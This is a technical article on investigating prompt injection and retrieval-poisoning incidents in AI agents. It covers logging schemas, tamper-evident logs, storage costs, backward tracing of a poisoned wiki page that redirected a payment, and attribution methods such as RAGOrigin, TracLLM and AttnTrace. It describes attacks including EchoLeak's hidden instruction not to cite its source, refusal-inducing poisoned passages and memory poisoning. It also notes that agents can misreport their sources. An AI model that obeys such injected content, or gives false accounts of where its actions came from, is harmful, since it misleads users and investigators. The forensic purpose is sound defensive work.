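The full specification from before the move has a field for a tool's result. Under that specification, logging software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. The new repository still makes content capture opt-in, according to Boyu Wang.

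| Needed for an investigation | Coalition for Secure AI attribute | OpenTelemetry field | On by default in OpenTelemetry? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body of a tool response | None (possibly inside `prompt_text`) | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| Tool arguments | `tool_calls` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | No |
| Full context | `prompt_text`, read generously | `gen_ai.input.messages` | No |
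| System prompt | No separate attribute | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
| Retrieved passages | `retrieved_docs` | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` (an identifier and score are enough) | No |
| Model version | `model_name/version` | `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes |
| Sampling settings | None | `gen_ai.request.temperature` and others | Yes |
| Identity used for a tool call | `identity` | None among the tool fields | – |
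| Content hash | None | None | – |

With the default settings, a trace of the invoice run would show that the agent opened a wiki page and then made a payment, along with times and token counts. It would contain neither account number. A reader could roughly estimate the page's length from the increase in input tokens at the next call, but could not recover its contents.

Turning everything on gives a much better record. `gen_ai.tool.call.result` contains what the tool returned, and `gen_ai.input.messages` contains what went to the model, in order, so comparing the two would show whether anything was filtered or cut in between. But the first field covers only successful calls, so an error message would appear only in the second. If the tool converts pages to text itself, neither field contains the original page. The specification also allows logging software to shorten messages, and some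 monitoring systems limit field size, so the log may contain only part of a page that the model received in full.

Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough to measure speed, but it may omit the one run in which an agent sent money to a thief. OpenTelemetry partly addresses this by recommending that production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern store the content elsewhere and put a reference in the span. Software that supports this should pass on the content of every call, whether or not the trace is sampled. The reference format was still a to-do item in the specification, so two products may use different formats.

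Both schemas are weakest at recording writes. The Coalition for Secure AI's schema has no attribute for a write to a retrieval store. OpenTelemetry's old list of operations included embedding and retrieval but no write. Its new repository has added memory operations, which Latitude uses, but a document pipeline that fills a vector database would still need its own log.

### Protecting the log

Wang and colleagues distinguish traces that are only logged from those that are tamper-evident or attested. The reader of an ordinary log has to trust whoever holds it. A tamper-evident log reveals later changes, and an attested one adds evidence about the system that produced the record, for example from a security chip. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, describes such chips recording how a host machine started up and was configured.

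The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls from a separate machine, the hash of entry *i* covers the entry's content *r<sub>i</sub>*, its sequence number and the hash of the entry before it:

*h<sub>i</sub>* = SHA-256(*h<sub>i−1</sub>*, *i*, *r<sub>i</sub>*)

Changing entry 500 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in entry 501. Deleting it leaves a gap in the numbering. Someone with full control of the database could recompute every hash from entry 500 onwards, so the operator also has to deposit the latest hash somewhere the operator doesn't control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes a blockchain for this purpose, points out that readers of any append-only log still have to trust the operator if the operator runs it.

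*NovaFabric* (2026) packages a whole agent session, signs it, adds a timestamp from a trusted service and enters it in a Merkle log. In a Merkle log, software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single root hash remains. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, so an operator can prove that one record is genuine without handing over the others.

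Few agent systems seem to offer any of this. Wang and colleagues found that the published descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared don't report tamper-evidence, signing or attestation. They collected 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, and they warn that something missing from this collection may still exist in the field. A system may also have protections that its paper doesn't mention. *aiAuthZ* and *NovaFabric* show that tamper-evident designs now exist, but they are little evidence of how many companies use them.

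A log can pass every integrity check and still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment from another preprint that injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. If the software never writes down an action, the remaining entries are all genuine and their hashes all match, so the chain can't reveal the omission.

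This makes it easier to prove that something happened than that it didn't. One authentic record of the wiki page in the context of call 3 proves that the model was exposed to it. The page's absence from the log proves that the model wasn't exposed only if an independent record would have revealed a missing entry. The wiki server's access log could do this, as could the payment system's record of who instructed the transfer.

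How much protection a log needs depends on who might want to alter it. An outsider who edited a wiki page usually has no access to the agent's records, so an ordinary log may be enough to trace the page. The risk is greater when a coding agent can run commands on the machine that stores its log, because an injected instruction could cause it to delete the log. Tamper-evidence also matters when the investigator and the log's owner have opposing interests, for instance if a customer and a software vendor disagree about whose system caused the payment.

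### Privacy and retention

A serious objection to keeping a complete record of tool responses is that it creates a second copy of everything the agent has read, which for an office agent includes people's mail. Storing content separately from ordinary monitoring data helps, because engineers who only need response times can work without access to the mail. Boyu Wang recommends deciding, before turning on content capture, what to capture, what to filter, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it.

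Filtering personal data out of the records can destroy evidence. A filter that masks bank details would remove the account number from both the wiki page and the payment call, the two values an investigator most needs to compare. One solution is to replace each number with a code computed from it using a secret key. The same number always gives the same code, so an investigator can still see whether the numbers match without being able to read them.

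Deletion raises a similar conflict, since an append-only log is supposed to keep everything and privacy law may require erasure. *aiAuthZ* resolves it by building the hash chain from a digest of the content instead of the stored content. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and logs the redaction. The chain can still be verified, and the log still keeps the time and outcome of the decision.

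The same separation lets an operator keep hashes much longer than content. Article 26(6) of the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems. *HANSARD* regards this as short compared with how long intruders go unnoticed and lawsuits take, and proposes keeping the hashes for years, since they take up almost no space. A hash can't bring back a deleted page, but if the wiki still has the page's old versions, an investigator can hash each one and look for a match.

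Hashes match only if the bytes are identical, so a page that displays the current time will never match. Hashing the extracted text as well as the raw page avoids some of these failures. A plain hash of a short value, such as an account number, gives little protection because anyone can hash every possible value until one matches. Hashes kept after their content is deleted should therefore use a secret key.

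Stored injections can still affect a model. If an investigator asks an AI assistant to summarise the logs, the poisoned page enters the context of that assistant, which may have access to the evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI-based forensic tools can become targets and suggests running them in isolated environments.

### Tools that the provider runs

Some model providers run tools such as web search on their own servers. The customer's software sends a question and receives an answer, perhaps with links, but the pages the model read never pass through the customer's systems, so the customer can't log them even with every logging option turned on. The same problem arose with EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, where Microsoft and OpenAI held the decisive records.

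*HANSARD* describes the evidence in realistic incidents as split among the model provider, the agent framework, the tool provider and the company using the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in auditing. *HANSARD* proposes that each party continuously publish the root of its Merkle log and disclose the contents only under legal process. A provider could then prove in court that a record dated from the time of the incident, without having revealed it earlier. This works only if providers agree to do it and their logs are complete.

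For now, customers can keep their own request, the full answer, any links in it and the identifier the provider attached to the response, which the provider's staff can search for. They can also negotiate in advance how long the provider keeps tool responses and whether it will release them after an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI's division of responsibilities is of limited help because it makes customers responsible for detecting incidents without requiring providers to hand over records.

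Where the task allows it, the more reliable option is for the customer to run the search tool. A gateway, a server that sits between the agent and outside services, is a partial alternative. Boyu Wang points out that a gateway records only what passes through it, so it misses tools that run inside the application.

Running the model locally doesn't guarantee a good record either. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examined the traces left by three programs that run models locally, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. It recommends that vendors such as the makers of Ollama and LM Studio offer companies an optional secure log that keeps full prompts and responses in one place, with a hash chain.

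### What storage costs

OpenTelemetry doesn't record content by default, partly because of the storage it would take. The amount of storage depends mostly on whether the operator stores the same text again at every call.

Suppose a run has *n* = 50 model calls. The first context is *B* = 40 KB, of which 39 KB is the system prompt and tool descriptions and 1 KB is the user's request. Each later call adds *a* = 10 KB, made up of an 8 KB tool response and 2 KB of the model's own output. Saving the full context at every call takes:

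*nB* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2 = 2,000 KB + 12,250 KB = 14.25 MB

Most of this is repetition, because the tool response from the first call appears in 49 contexts. If the operator stores each distinct part once, the text takes *B* + *a*(*n* − 1) = 530 KB. Each context record then becomes an ordered list of content hashes. The 50 lists contain 2,600 hashes of 32 bytes each, which adds 83 KB and brings the total to 613 KB. Software can rebuild any of the 50 contexts exactly by looking up its hashes in order.

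Storage falls further when runs share content. In the third row of the table, the system prompt and tool descriptions are stored once for all runs. In the fourth, 60% of tool-response text is also assumed to be in the store already, because many runs read the same pages.

| Method | Per run | Per day, at 10,000 runs | Over 180 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full context at every call | 14.25 MB | 142.5 GB | 25.7 TB |
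| Each part once per run | 613 KB | 6.1 GB | 1.1 TB |
| Shared prompt and tool descriptions | 574 KB | 5.7 GB | 1.0 TB |
| Shared tool responses as well | 339 KB | 3.4 GB | 0.6 TB |

The last method needs about 1/42 of the space of the first. The savings are greater for longer runs because the size of full copies grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. At 200 calls, full copies take 207 MB, while storing each part once takes 3.3 MB without any sharing between runs.

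These figures cover only the text that reached the model. Raw web pages are often much larger. If the raw body of each tool response averages 100 KB and 60% are repeats, they add 19.6 GB a day, nearly six times as much as everything else in the last row. The total could be higher, because a page with a changing advertisement or timestamp counts as new every time. An operator who can't afford this much storage could keep raw bodies for a few weeks and the converted text for longer, but would lose the hidden formatting if an incident were discovered after the raw bodies had been deleted.

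Shared storage complicates deletion. If 300 runs read the same email, erasing it for privacy reasons removes its text from all 300 context records. The hash remains in each list, so the operator can still confirm that all 300 runs received the same content and count those affected.

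## Finding which artifact entered the context

Suppose the operator kept the records described above, and in April the paper supplier complains that its March invoice is unpaid. The investigator finds that the agent sent the money to an account ending in 9920, which isn't the supplier's. That payment is the anomalous event, the suspicious action that starts an investigation. The investigator has to find the content that contained the account number, and then who wrote it.

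### The backward procedure

1. Match the payment to a tool call in the agent's log. A payment reference is best, but the amount, account number and time are often enough.
2. Find the model call whose output requested that tool call. In the invoice run, this is call 3.
3. Open the context record for that call, which is the stored copy of everything the model received, and list each part that came from outside.
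4. For each of those parts, find the earliest context record that contains it and the tool response that supplied it.
5. Follow the tool response to its outside source, and find out which version was live at the time and who wrote it.

Step 1 can go wrong if the agent retried the payment or the bank processed it a day later. Step 3 takes more judgement, because "outside" is not always obvious:

| Part of the context at call 3 | First appeared | Who could have written it | Outside source |
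| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Call 1 | The agent's developer | None |
| Tool descriptions | Call 1 | The tools' developers | Possibly, if another company supplies a tool |
| Request to pay the invoice | Call 1 | The user | None |
| Invoice email | Call 2 | Anyone who can email the user | The message in the mailbox |
| The model's own tool requests | Calls 2 and 3 | The model | None directly |
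| Wiki page | Call 3 | Anyone who can edit the wiki | The page, as it stood at that moment |

The model's own output belongs on the list because it can contain outside content. If the invoice email named the wiki page to open, the model's request for that page came partly from the email, so the email needs examining too. Summaries and reports from sub-agents belong on the list for the same reason.

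Searching each part of the context for the account number shortens the list of possible sources. In this run only the wiki page contains 9920, so it is the obvious candidate. The search should allow for different formats, since a page may print the number with spaces and the payment call may omit them. If the number appears nowhere, the context record may be incomplete, or the model may have hallucinated the number. If it appears in both the email and the wiki page, the investigator has to follow both, because either author could have copied it from the other.

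This search works well for false data because the payment contains the attacker's value. It is less useful for a hidden instruction to delete a file, because the tool call may share no wording with the page. The investigator then has to read every part that came from outside and look for text addressed to a machine.

The trail may also end at something an agent wrote, such as the payments file behind the April payment. The investigator then repeats the procedure to find out why the agent wrote it.

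### Injection source and injection point

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the injection source from the injection point. The source is the outside object that carried the malicious content, and the point is the logged step at which that content first entered the context. In the invoice run, the source is the wiki page, and the point is the tool response that returned that page between calls 2 and 3.

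A defender who knows the source can correct the page, suspend the account that edited it, check that account's other edits and warn colleagues who may have copied the number by hand. Knowing where the page entered the context lets them change how the agent takes in content, for example by requiring a person to confirm any bank details from the wiki. They can also identify the earliest call in the run that the page could have affected.

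Correcting a false number on a wiki doesn't stop the agent from relying on the next false page, and restricting only the agent leaves the number there for people and other agents to use. If the attacker owns the website, they can take it down after the attack, and the defender can then examine only the point where its content entered the agent's context.

In EchoLeak, the injection point is the retrieval that followed the employee's question. The email's earlier arrival in the mailbox matters only for finding the sender. These two events are easy to confuse when an agent uses a retrieval store.

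A single source can also have several entry points, for instance when one agent opens a page and another finds it through a search. Each agent then needs its own fix.

### Matching content to its source

Steps 4 and 5 depend on recognising the same content in two places. The investigator can compare identifiers, hashes or the text itself, and each comparison fails in different circumstances.

| What happened to the content | Identifier | Hash | Text similarity |
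| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Matches | Matches | Very high |
| The tool cut off the end | Matches | Fails | High if the cut was small |
| A model summarised it | Matches only if the summary names its source | Fails | Uncertain |
| Someone paraphrased it in a new document | Fails | Fails | Weaker |
| Someone edited the source after the run | Matches, but may lead to the wrong version | Fails against the current page | Often very high |
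| Two sources hold the same text | Tells them apart | Matches both | Very high for both |

The most useful evidence is an identifier that links part of the context to a stored tool response, because it shows which of several identical copies the model received. This works only if the software attached the identifier when the response arrived and kept it through every later step. An identifier may also specify a location rather than a particular version of the text. A wiki page, for example, keeps the same address after an edit, so the investigator also needs a version number or the exact retrieval time.

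A summary's hash won't match its source's, but hashing each paragraph separately can identify a page that has only partly changed. If 19 of a page's 20 paragraphs match, the investigator has found the page and knows which paragraph to check for the edit.

When no artifact matches exactly, investigators can use text similarity to find the source. One common measure splits each text into overlapping runs of three words, then divides the number of runs the two texts share by the number that appear in either. This measure can miss a paraphrase, which may share almost no runs with its source. Comparing embedding vectors works better when the wording has changed, but it also gives high scores to benign pages on the same subject.

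Neither measure detects a changed account number well. A 300-word page contains 298 three-word runs. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so the clean and poisoned versions share 295 runs out of 301 (assuming no run repeats) and score 0.98. An investigator who relied on that score could easily mistake the corrected page for the one the agent read. Investigators should therefore use similarity only to find candidates, then compare the values that matter digit by digit.

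### Typed links

The steps of the backward procedure don't all prove the same thing. Wang and colleagues represent an agent run as a graph in which the nodes are artifacts and steps, and nine types of link connect them. Four of these are particularly relevant to tracing an artifact:

| Link | Meaning | Example from the invoice run | How to establish it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | A step took in an artifact | Call 3 received the wiki page | Read it from the log |
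| Generate | A step produced an artifact | The wiki lookup returned the page | Read it from the log |
| Derive | One artifact's content is a transformation of another's | The number in the payments file comes from the wiki page | Compare the contents, or find a record of the transformation |
| Depend-on | An artifact or earlier step shaped what a later step did | Call 3 would have chosen another account without the page | Infer it, for instance by replay |

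No link records merely that one event followed another, because timestamps already give the order and a payment made two seconds after the agent opened a page may have nothing to do with that page.

Use links identify a superset of the artifacts that directly affected a model call. Let *U* be the set of artifacts that call 3 used and *D* the set on which it directly depended. Then *D* ⊆ *U*, because an artifact can directly affect a model call only if the model received it. The two sets are rarely equal. If a mailbox search returned twenty emails, all twenty are in *U*, but the payment may have depended on only one.

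Wang and colleagues limit the claim to artifacts. A decision can also depend on an earlier event, such as a timeout that made the agent switch tools. In practice, the context record must also be complete.

Finding an indirect cause requires following several links. The April payment call used the payments file, the March run generated that file, and a call in the March run used the wiki page. The number of candidate artifacts grows quickly with each step back. If a call used 20 artifacts, and earlier runs wrote five of them, reading 20 artifacts for each, one step back raises the total from 20 to as many as 120.

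Derive links help narrow the search. Only the wiki page contained the number that ended up in the payments file, so the investigator can set aside the other artifacts that the March run read, at least as sources of that number. However, an investigator who follows only Derive links can miss a cause. An instruction hidden in an email could have led the agent to trust the wiki page over the invoice, even though the number didn't come from the email.

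#### Where the links come from

Links also differ in reliability. Wang and colleagues call a link instrumented if the agent's software recorded it during the run, inferred if a person or model assigned it afterwards, and declared if the agent itself reported it. Use links are always instrumented, and Depend-on links are always inferred.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that infers links between untrusted sources and sensitive tool calls. It reads the complete execution log after the run and reconstructs which source influenced which call, and by what path. Because the links are inferred, they might be wrong even if the log is entirely accurate.

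For declared links, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) requires the agent to report where every argument came from, by adding instructions to the system prompt and extra fields to each tool. It doesn't rely on these reports alone, which seems wise because a model can cite a passage it never used or act on a memory it never mentions. Attackers can also interfere with the reports. The EchoLeak email, for example, contained an instruction for Copilot not to cite it.

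A declared link can still be useful when it conflicts with the log. If the agent reports that the account number came from the invoice email, but the log shows that only the wiki page contained it, the report is wrong and the investigator has a reason to examine both more closely. The model's written reasoning can be useful in the same way. Wang and colleagues also class it as declared, because the model produced the text and it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

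An investigation report should give the origin of each link, because a single declared link limits the reliability of the whole chain. Even a fully instrumented chain may not show whether content was malicious. *AgentSentry* (2026), a different system despite the name, notes that harmless and injected content can enter through the same authorised tool and leave similar traces. A clean wiki page and a poisoned one would have the same Use and Generate links, so the investigator has to read the pages themselves.

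### When nobody logged the retrieval

All of this assumes that the operator has a context record, but many operators don't log which passages a retrieval store returned. Suppose a user asked an assistant for the supplier's account number, received the false one and reported the error. Without a log, the investigator has only the question, the wrong answer and a store that may hold millions of passages.

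Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed a method called RAGForensics for this situation. It needs full access to the text in the store, and it has to be able to query the search software and a language model, but it doesn't need their internal parameters. If the system normally retrieves *K* passages per question, the method works as follows:

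1. Search the store with the user's question and take the top *K* passages.
2. For each passage, ask a language model whether the passage tries to induce the reported wrong answer. The model has to ignore whether the answer is true.
3. Set aside the passages it identifies as poisoned, and search again without them.
4. Stop when *K* passages have passed as benign.

With *K* = 5 and poisoned passages in the first five places, a perfect judge would reject those five, accept the next five and stop after ten judgements. Without the repeated search, poisoned passages ranked just below the top five would move up and cause the same error again.

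In tests on three question sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO), RAGForensics correctly classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of passages as poisoned or benign. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the benign ones. The tests used three attacks, each of which added five passages per question. Two planted persuasive false text and the third planted instructions. GPT-4o-mini both answered the questions and judged whether passages were poisoned. When the attacker added text meant to mislead that judgment, RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7% of the poisoned passages.

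One of the comparison methods was to ask the answering model which passages it had used, and its answer is a declared link. This method missed at most 1.6% of the planted instructions but between 17.1% and 33.3% of the false text. A model's account of its sources therefore seems least reliable for false text, which is also the hardest kind of poisoning to spot in a log.

#### RAGOrigin

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested RAGForensics against more attacks and proposed a replacement, RAGOrigin. It shares most of its authors with the RAGForensics paper, so this isn't an independent comparison. RAGForensics missed most of the passages from the new attacks that make the assistant refuse to answer, apparently because instructions in those passages misled the judge.

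RAGOrigin, which doesn't ask a model for a verdict on each passage, first determines how much of the store to examine. It ranks all passages by similarity to the question, divides them into groups of *K*, and has the language model answer the question from each group in order. A second model checks whether each answer matches the reported wrong answer. The process stops once half of the groups tested have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first two groups reproduce it and the next two don't, RAGOrigin examines four groups, or 20 passages when *K* = 5.

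It then gives each passage *u* three scores:

- ES(*u*) is the similarity between the vectors of the passage and the question.
- SC(*u*) is the average log probability that a small language model assigns to the words of the question after reading the passage. It is high when the passage is closely related to the question.
- GC(*u*) is the average log probability that the same model assigns to the wrong answer, given the passage and the question.

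Because the scores have different scales, RAGOrigin converts each into a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the passages under examination. The responsibility score is their mean:

RS(*u*) = (*z*<sub>ES</sub>(*u*) + *z*<sub>SC</sub>(*u*) + *z*<sub>GC</sub>(*u*)) / 3

Finally, RAGOrigin clusters the passages into two groups by this score and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned, so investigators don't have to choose a threshold or know how many passages the attacker planted.

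The main tests used five collections with stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, nine attacks and 100 wrong answers for each combination. Again, each attack planted five passages per question and the system retrieved five. These are the results for two of the collections:

| Collection and attacker's aim | Poisoned passages missed: RAGForensics | Poisoned passages missed: RAGOrigin | Benign passages flagged: RAGForensics | Benign passages flagged: RAGOrigin |
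| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions, a chosen false answer | 0–1% | 0% | 4–5% | 0–3% |
| Natural Questions, a refusal | 61–80% | 0% | 0–2% | 0–1% |
| HotpotQA, a chosen false answer | 0–1% | 0% | 2–6% | 1–2% |
| HotpotQA, a refusal | 54–87% | 0% | 0–4% | 0–3% |

Across all five collections, the refusal attacks still worked 55% to 97% of the time after the researchers removed everything RAGForensics flagged, but removing what RAGOrigin flagged stopped them completely. RAGOrigin also worked on a store of 16.7 million passages, and when the user's question or report was worded differently from the original. Each investigation took at most about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs.

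These results may overstate how well both methods work. The attacker usually planted as many passages as the system retrieved, so the model's context could consist almost entirely of poisoned text. In practice, however, a false account number may sit in a single edited passage surrounded by correct ones. RAGOrigin also covers only single questions, whereas an agent may write its own search query partway through a long task, and that query may be missing from the log too.

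### If the store has changed

Both methods search the store as it is during the investigation, so they can find poisoned passages only if those passages are still there. When Zhang and colleagues added ten relevant passages per question to the store after the wrong answer, RAGOrigin still classified at least 98% of passages correctly. In another test, the attacker deleted the passages containing the correct answer, and RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of the poisoned passages. Neither test covers an attacker who edits or deletes the poisoned passage itself.

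This happened in the earlier example, where the store held the false number from 10:05 to 17:40 on 9 March. An investigator running RAGForensics in April would probably get an empty list, because no remaining passage supports the false answer. An empty list and a correct new answer are together at least a hint that the store has changed.

RAGOrigin might well do worse by flagging a harmless passage, since its clustering step always produces a higher-scoring group. It includes a check for errors that don't come from poisoning, which asks the language model the question without any passages and looks for the same wrong answer. The check identified 97% of such errors in the paper's tests, but it wouldn't help here because the model is unlikely to produce 9920 by itself.

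If the operator has a write log, the investigator should use it to rebuild the store as it was at 14:30 on 9 March, then run the method on that copy with the embedding model in use at the time.

Even when run on the right copy, both methods find passages that could have produced the answer, but don't prove that the assistant retrieved them when it answered. That link is inferred. Both methods also rely on honest reports. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong to get good passages deleted, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person review the findings.

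## Testing whether the artifact changed a decision

In the invoice run, the matching account number makes the wiki page the obvious source, but the match is only indirect evidence that the page caused the payment. When an action shares no wording with anything the agent read, any of a dozen artifacts in the context could have prompted it.

Attribution methods score each part of the context by its contribution to the output. Replay runs the recorded call again with the artifact kept, removed or replaced. Both apply to one decision at a time and need the complete context for it.

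### Leave-one-out and Shapley scores

Let *C* be the context, *o* the recorded output (here, the payment request) and *a* the artifact. The leave-one-out score is the probability of the output with the full context minus its probability without the artifact:

LOO(*a*) = P(*o* | *C*) − P(*o* | *C* without *a*)

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so P(*o* | *C*) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in *o*. Software with access to those probabilities can calculate this product without generating any text. If the payment request has a probability of 0.9 with the wiki page and almost 0 without it, the page's score is about 0.9.

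The score fails when the context contains two copies of the same injected text. Suppose the agent had read both the wiki page and a second page that repeats its payment details. Removing either page leaves the other, so the probability of the payment stays at 0.9, and each page scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. An investigator who relied on leave-one-out would wrongly rule out both pages, even though no other artifact could have caused the payment.

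The Shapley value avoids this by testing the artifact in every possible combination with the others. If the context consists of *n* texts and *v*(*R*) is the probability of the output when only the texts in *R* are present, the Shapley value of *a* is:

φ(*a*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> [ |*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*R* ∪ {*a*}) − *v*(*R*) ]

The sum runs over every set *R* of texts that leaves out *a*. Adding the texts to the context one at a time in random order, and averaging the rise in probability when *a* is added over all orders, gives the same score. With two identical pages, the first one added raises the probability by 0.9 and the second doesn't change it. Each page comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.45.

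A third score, the single-text score, is the probability of the output when the artifact is the only text in the context. The three scores differ depending on how two texts, A and B, work together:

| Situation | Single-text score of A | Leave-one-out score of A | Shapley value of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone causes the output, and B is irrelevant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Either A or B is enough | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
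| The output needs both A and B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The Shapley value identifies A in all three situations, but it can't distinguish the last two. The difference matters because the defender has to remove both texts to stop the attack if either alone can produce the output, but only one if both are required.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) measured how badly duplicates affect leave-one-out. The researchers planted the same malicious instruction five times at random places in long documents, cut the documents into 100-word passages, and had each method pick the five passages that contributed most to the wrong answer. Across three collections, 17% to 21% of the passages that leave-one-out picked were malicious (precision), and it picked 13% to 18% of all the malicious passages (recall). Duplicates also occur without an attacker, since email replies quote earlier messages and agents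 copy values into their own files.

The main drawback of the Shapley value is that it is slow to compute. Twenty texts have about a million possible combinations, so software samples random orders of the texts instead of testing every combination. Even with 20 orders, the calculation took an average of 1,876 seconds per answer on documents of about 11,000 words, and 4,280 seconds on documents of about 18,000 words.

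### Searching over groups of text

TracLLM reduces the cost by scoring groups of texts before individual ones. It takes the user's instruction, the context divided into texts, the recorded output and the number *K* of texts to report, and it needs to query the model. It then works as follows:

1. Divide the context in half repeatedly until there are more than *K* groups.
2. Score each group as if it were a single text.
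3. Keep the *K* groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2, until every group contains one text.

With 160 texts and *K* = 5, TracLLM starts with eight groups of 20. It keeps five, splits them into ten groups of 10, keeps five of those, and reaches single texts after about six rounds. It scores at most ten groups per round.

TracLLM also changes how the scores are calculated. A text that affects the output only in combination with another contributes nothing in the orders where it comes before the other, which lowers its average. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of the increases in probability. It runs the search with single-text, leave-one-out and Shapley scores (doubling the leave-one-out scores), and gives each text the highest of the three. These choices help it rank texts, but the final score no longer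 estimates how much the text changed the probability of the output.

Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search will find the responsible texts if three conditions hold. The output must appear exactly when all the texts in some set are present, or exactly when at least one of them is; *K* must be at least the size of the set; and the Shapley values must be exact. Real models rarely follow such a strict rule, but the proof suggests that an attacker will find it hard to write text that works reliably and also escapes the search.

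Showing the model one passage at a time was nearly as accurate as TracLLM when there were five copies of the malicious instruction, and on the shorter documents it took about 4 seconds instead of about 400. TracLLM's advantage was larger with a single malicious instruction, where recall was 0.93 for TracLLM and 0.84 for the one-passage test. The gap was much larger, 0.95 to 0.14, when two planted texts worked only together. An investigator could reasonably start with the one-passage test and turn to TracLLM if no single passage reproduces the output.

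TracLLM doesn't need the model's internal weights, but it works best with the output probabilities. For models that don't provide them, it compares each new output with the recorded one using BLEU, a measure of word overlap. In a test on GPT-4o-mini with three planted instructions, this version had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.90. But word overlap seems a poor measure for payments, because two requests that differ only in the account number are nearly identical. It would be better to check whether each new output pays 9920.

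For long outputs, Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest separating the factual statements and tracing each one. The equivalent for a tool call is to trace each argument separately, because a payment's amount may come from the invoice email and its account number from the wiki.

### Reading attention weights

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, developed a faster method that uses the model's attention weights. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much each of them contributes to the model's representation of the current one. AttnTrace takes the instruction, the divided context and the recorded output, and calculates scores from these weights:

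1. Choose 40% of the texts at random and run the model on the instruction, those texts and the output.
2. For each token in the context, average the attention it receives from the output tokens, across all layers.
3. Score each text by averaging its five highest-scoring tokens.
4. Repeat with 30 random selections, average the results, and report the texts with the highest scores.

Step 3 ignores most of each text because attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops. The random selections address the problem with duplicates that also makes leave-one-out fail. The attention weights at each step add up to 1, so texts that support the same output share the attention. If the model represents *m* of the relevant tokens identically, each can receive at most 1/*m* of it. When AttnTrace selects 40% of the texts, a selected text appears without its duplicate about 60% of the time,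 which makes its importance easier to see.

The table gives precision, recall and average time per output with Llama-3.1-8B on data-centre GPUs. The tests used planted instructions on the first three collections and planted false text on the last three, with five malicious texts per question.

| Collection | Leave-one-out | TracLLM | AttnTrace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | 0.17 / 0.13 / 192.1 s | 0.94 / 0.77 / 403.7 s | 0.99 / 0.81 / 21.7 s |
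| NarrativeQA | 0.21 / 0.18 / 464.4 s | 0.96 / 0.84 / 644.7 s | 0.96 / 0.85 / 44.0 s |
| QMSum | 0.19 / 0.15 / 181.5 s | 0.98 / 0.77 / 358.8 s | 0.99 / 0.78 / 19.4 s |
| Natural Questions | 0.24 / 0.24 / 32.5 s | 0.89 / 0.89 / 144.2 s | 0.96 / 0.96 / 8.5 s |
| HotpotQA | 0.27 / 0.27 / 27.1 s | 0.80 / 0.80 / 135.3 s | 0.95 / 0.95 / 8.1 s |
| MS-MARCO | 0.34 / 0.34 / 18.8 s | 0.78 / 0.79 / 96.4 s | 0.89 / 0.89 / 5.8 s |

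(Recall is lower on the first three collections partly because an instruction that crosses a boundary makes two passages malicious, while each method could report only five.)

AttnTrace needs access to a model's weights, which providers of closed models don't give, so Wang, Geng and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in. With three instructions planted in MuSiQue documents, AttnTrace found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's wrong answers. Removing the passages it reported cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to 0%. This drop matters more to an investigator than the 92% figure, because the attention weights came from Llama but GPT-5 made the decision.

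Most of these tests used answers to questions, but one involved an agent's actions. It used AgentPoison, an attack on agents' memory, to plant three malicious texts in the memory of a healthcare agent, which retrieved 50 texts for each query. AttnTrace reported five texts per query and found all three malicious ones. Its precision was 0.60, the highest possible with three malicious texts among five reported. Removing all five reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 3%. With four other ways of constructing the attack, recall was between 0.94 and 1.0. TracLLM did about equally well in its own version of this test.

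The result is encouraging for incidents that involve memory, but two of the five texts in each report were benign. AttnTrace always returns as many texts as requested, even if none of them had much effect, so a place in the top five is only a reason to test a text further.

### Locating the injected words

Sometimes the investigator knows which artifact is suspicious but not which part of it. A web page may contain hundreds of user comments, of which one is malicious. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, addressed this with a method that takes the user's instruction and the contaminated text. It needs no access to the attacked model and doesn't use the model's output:

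1. Divide the text into segments. PromptLocate starts a new segment at sentence boundaries and wherever two neighbouring words have sufficiently different embeddings.
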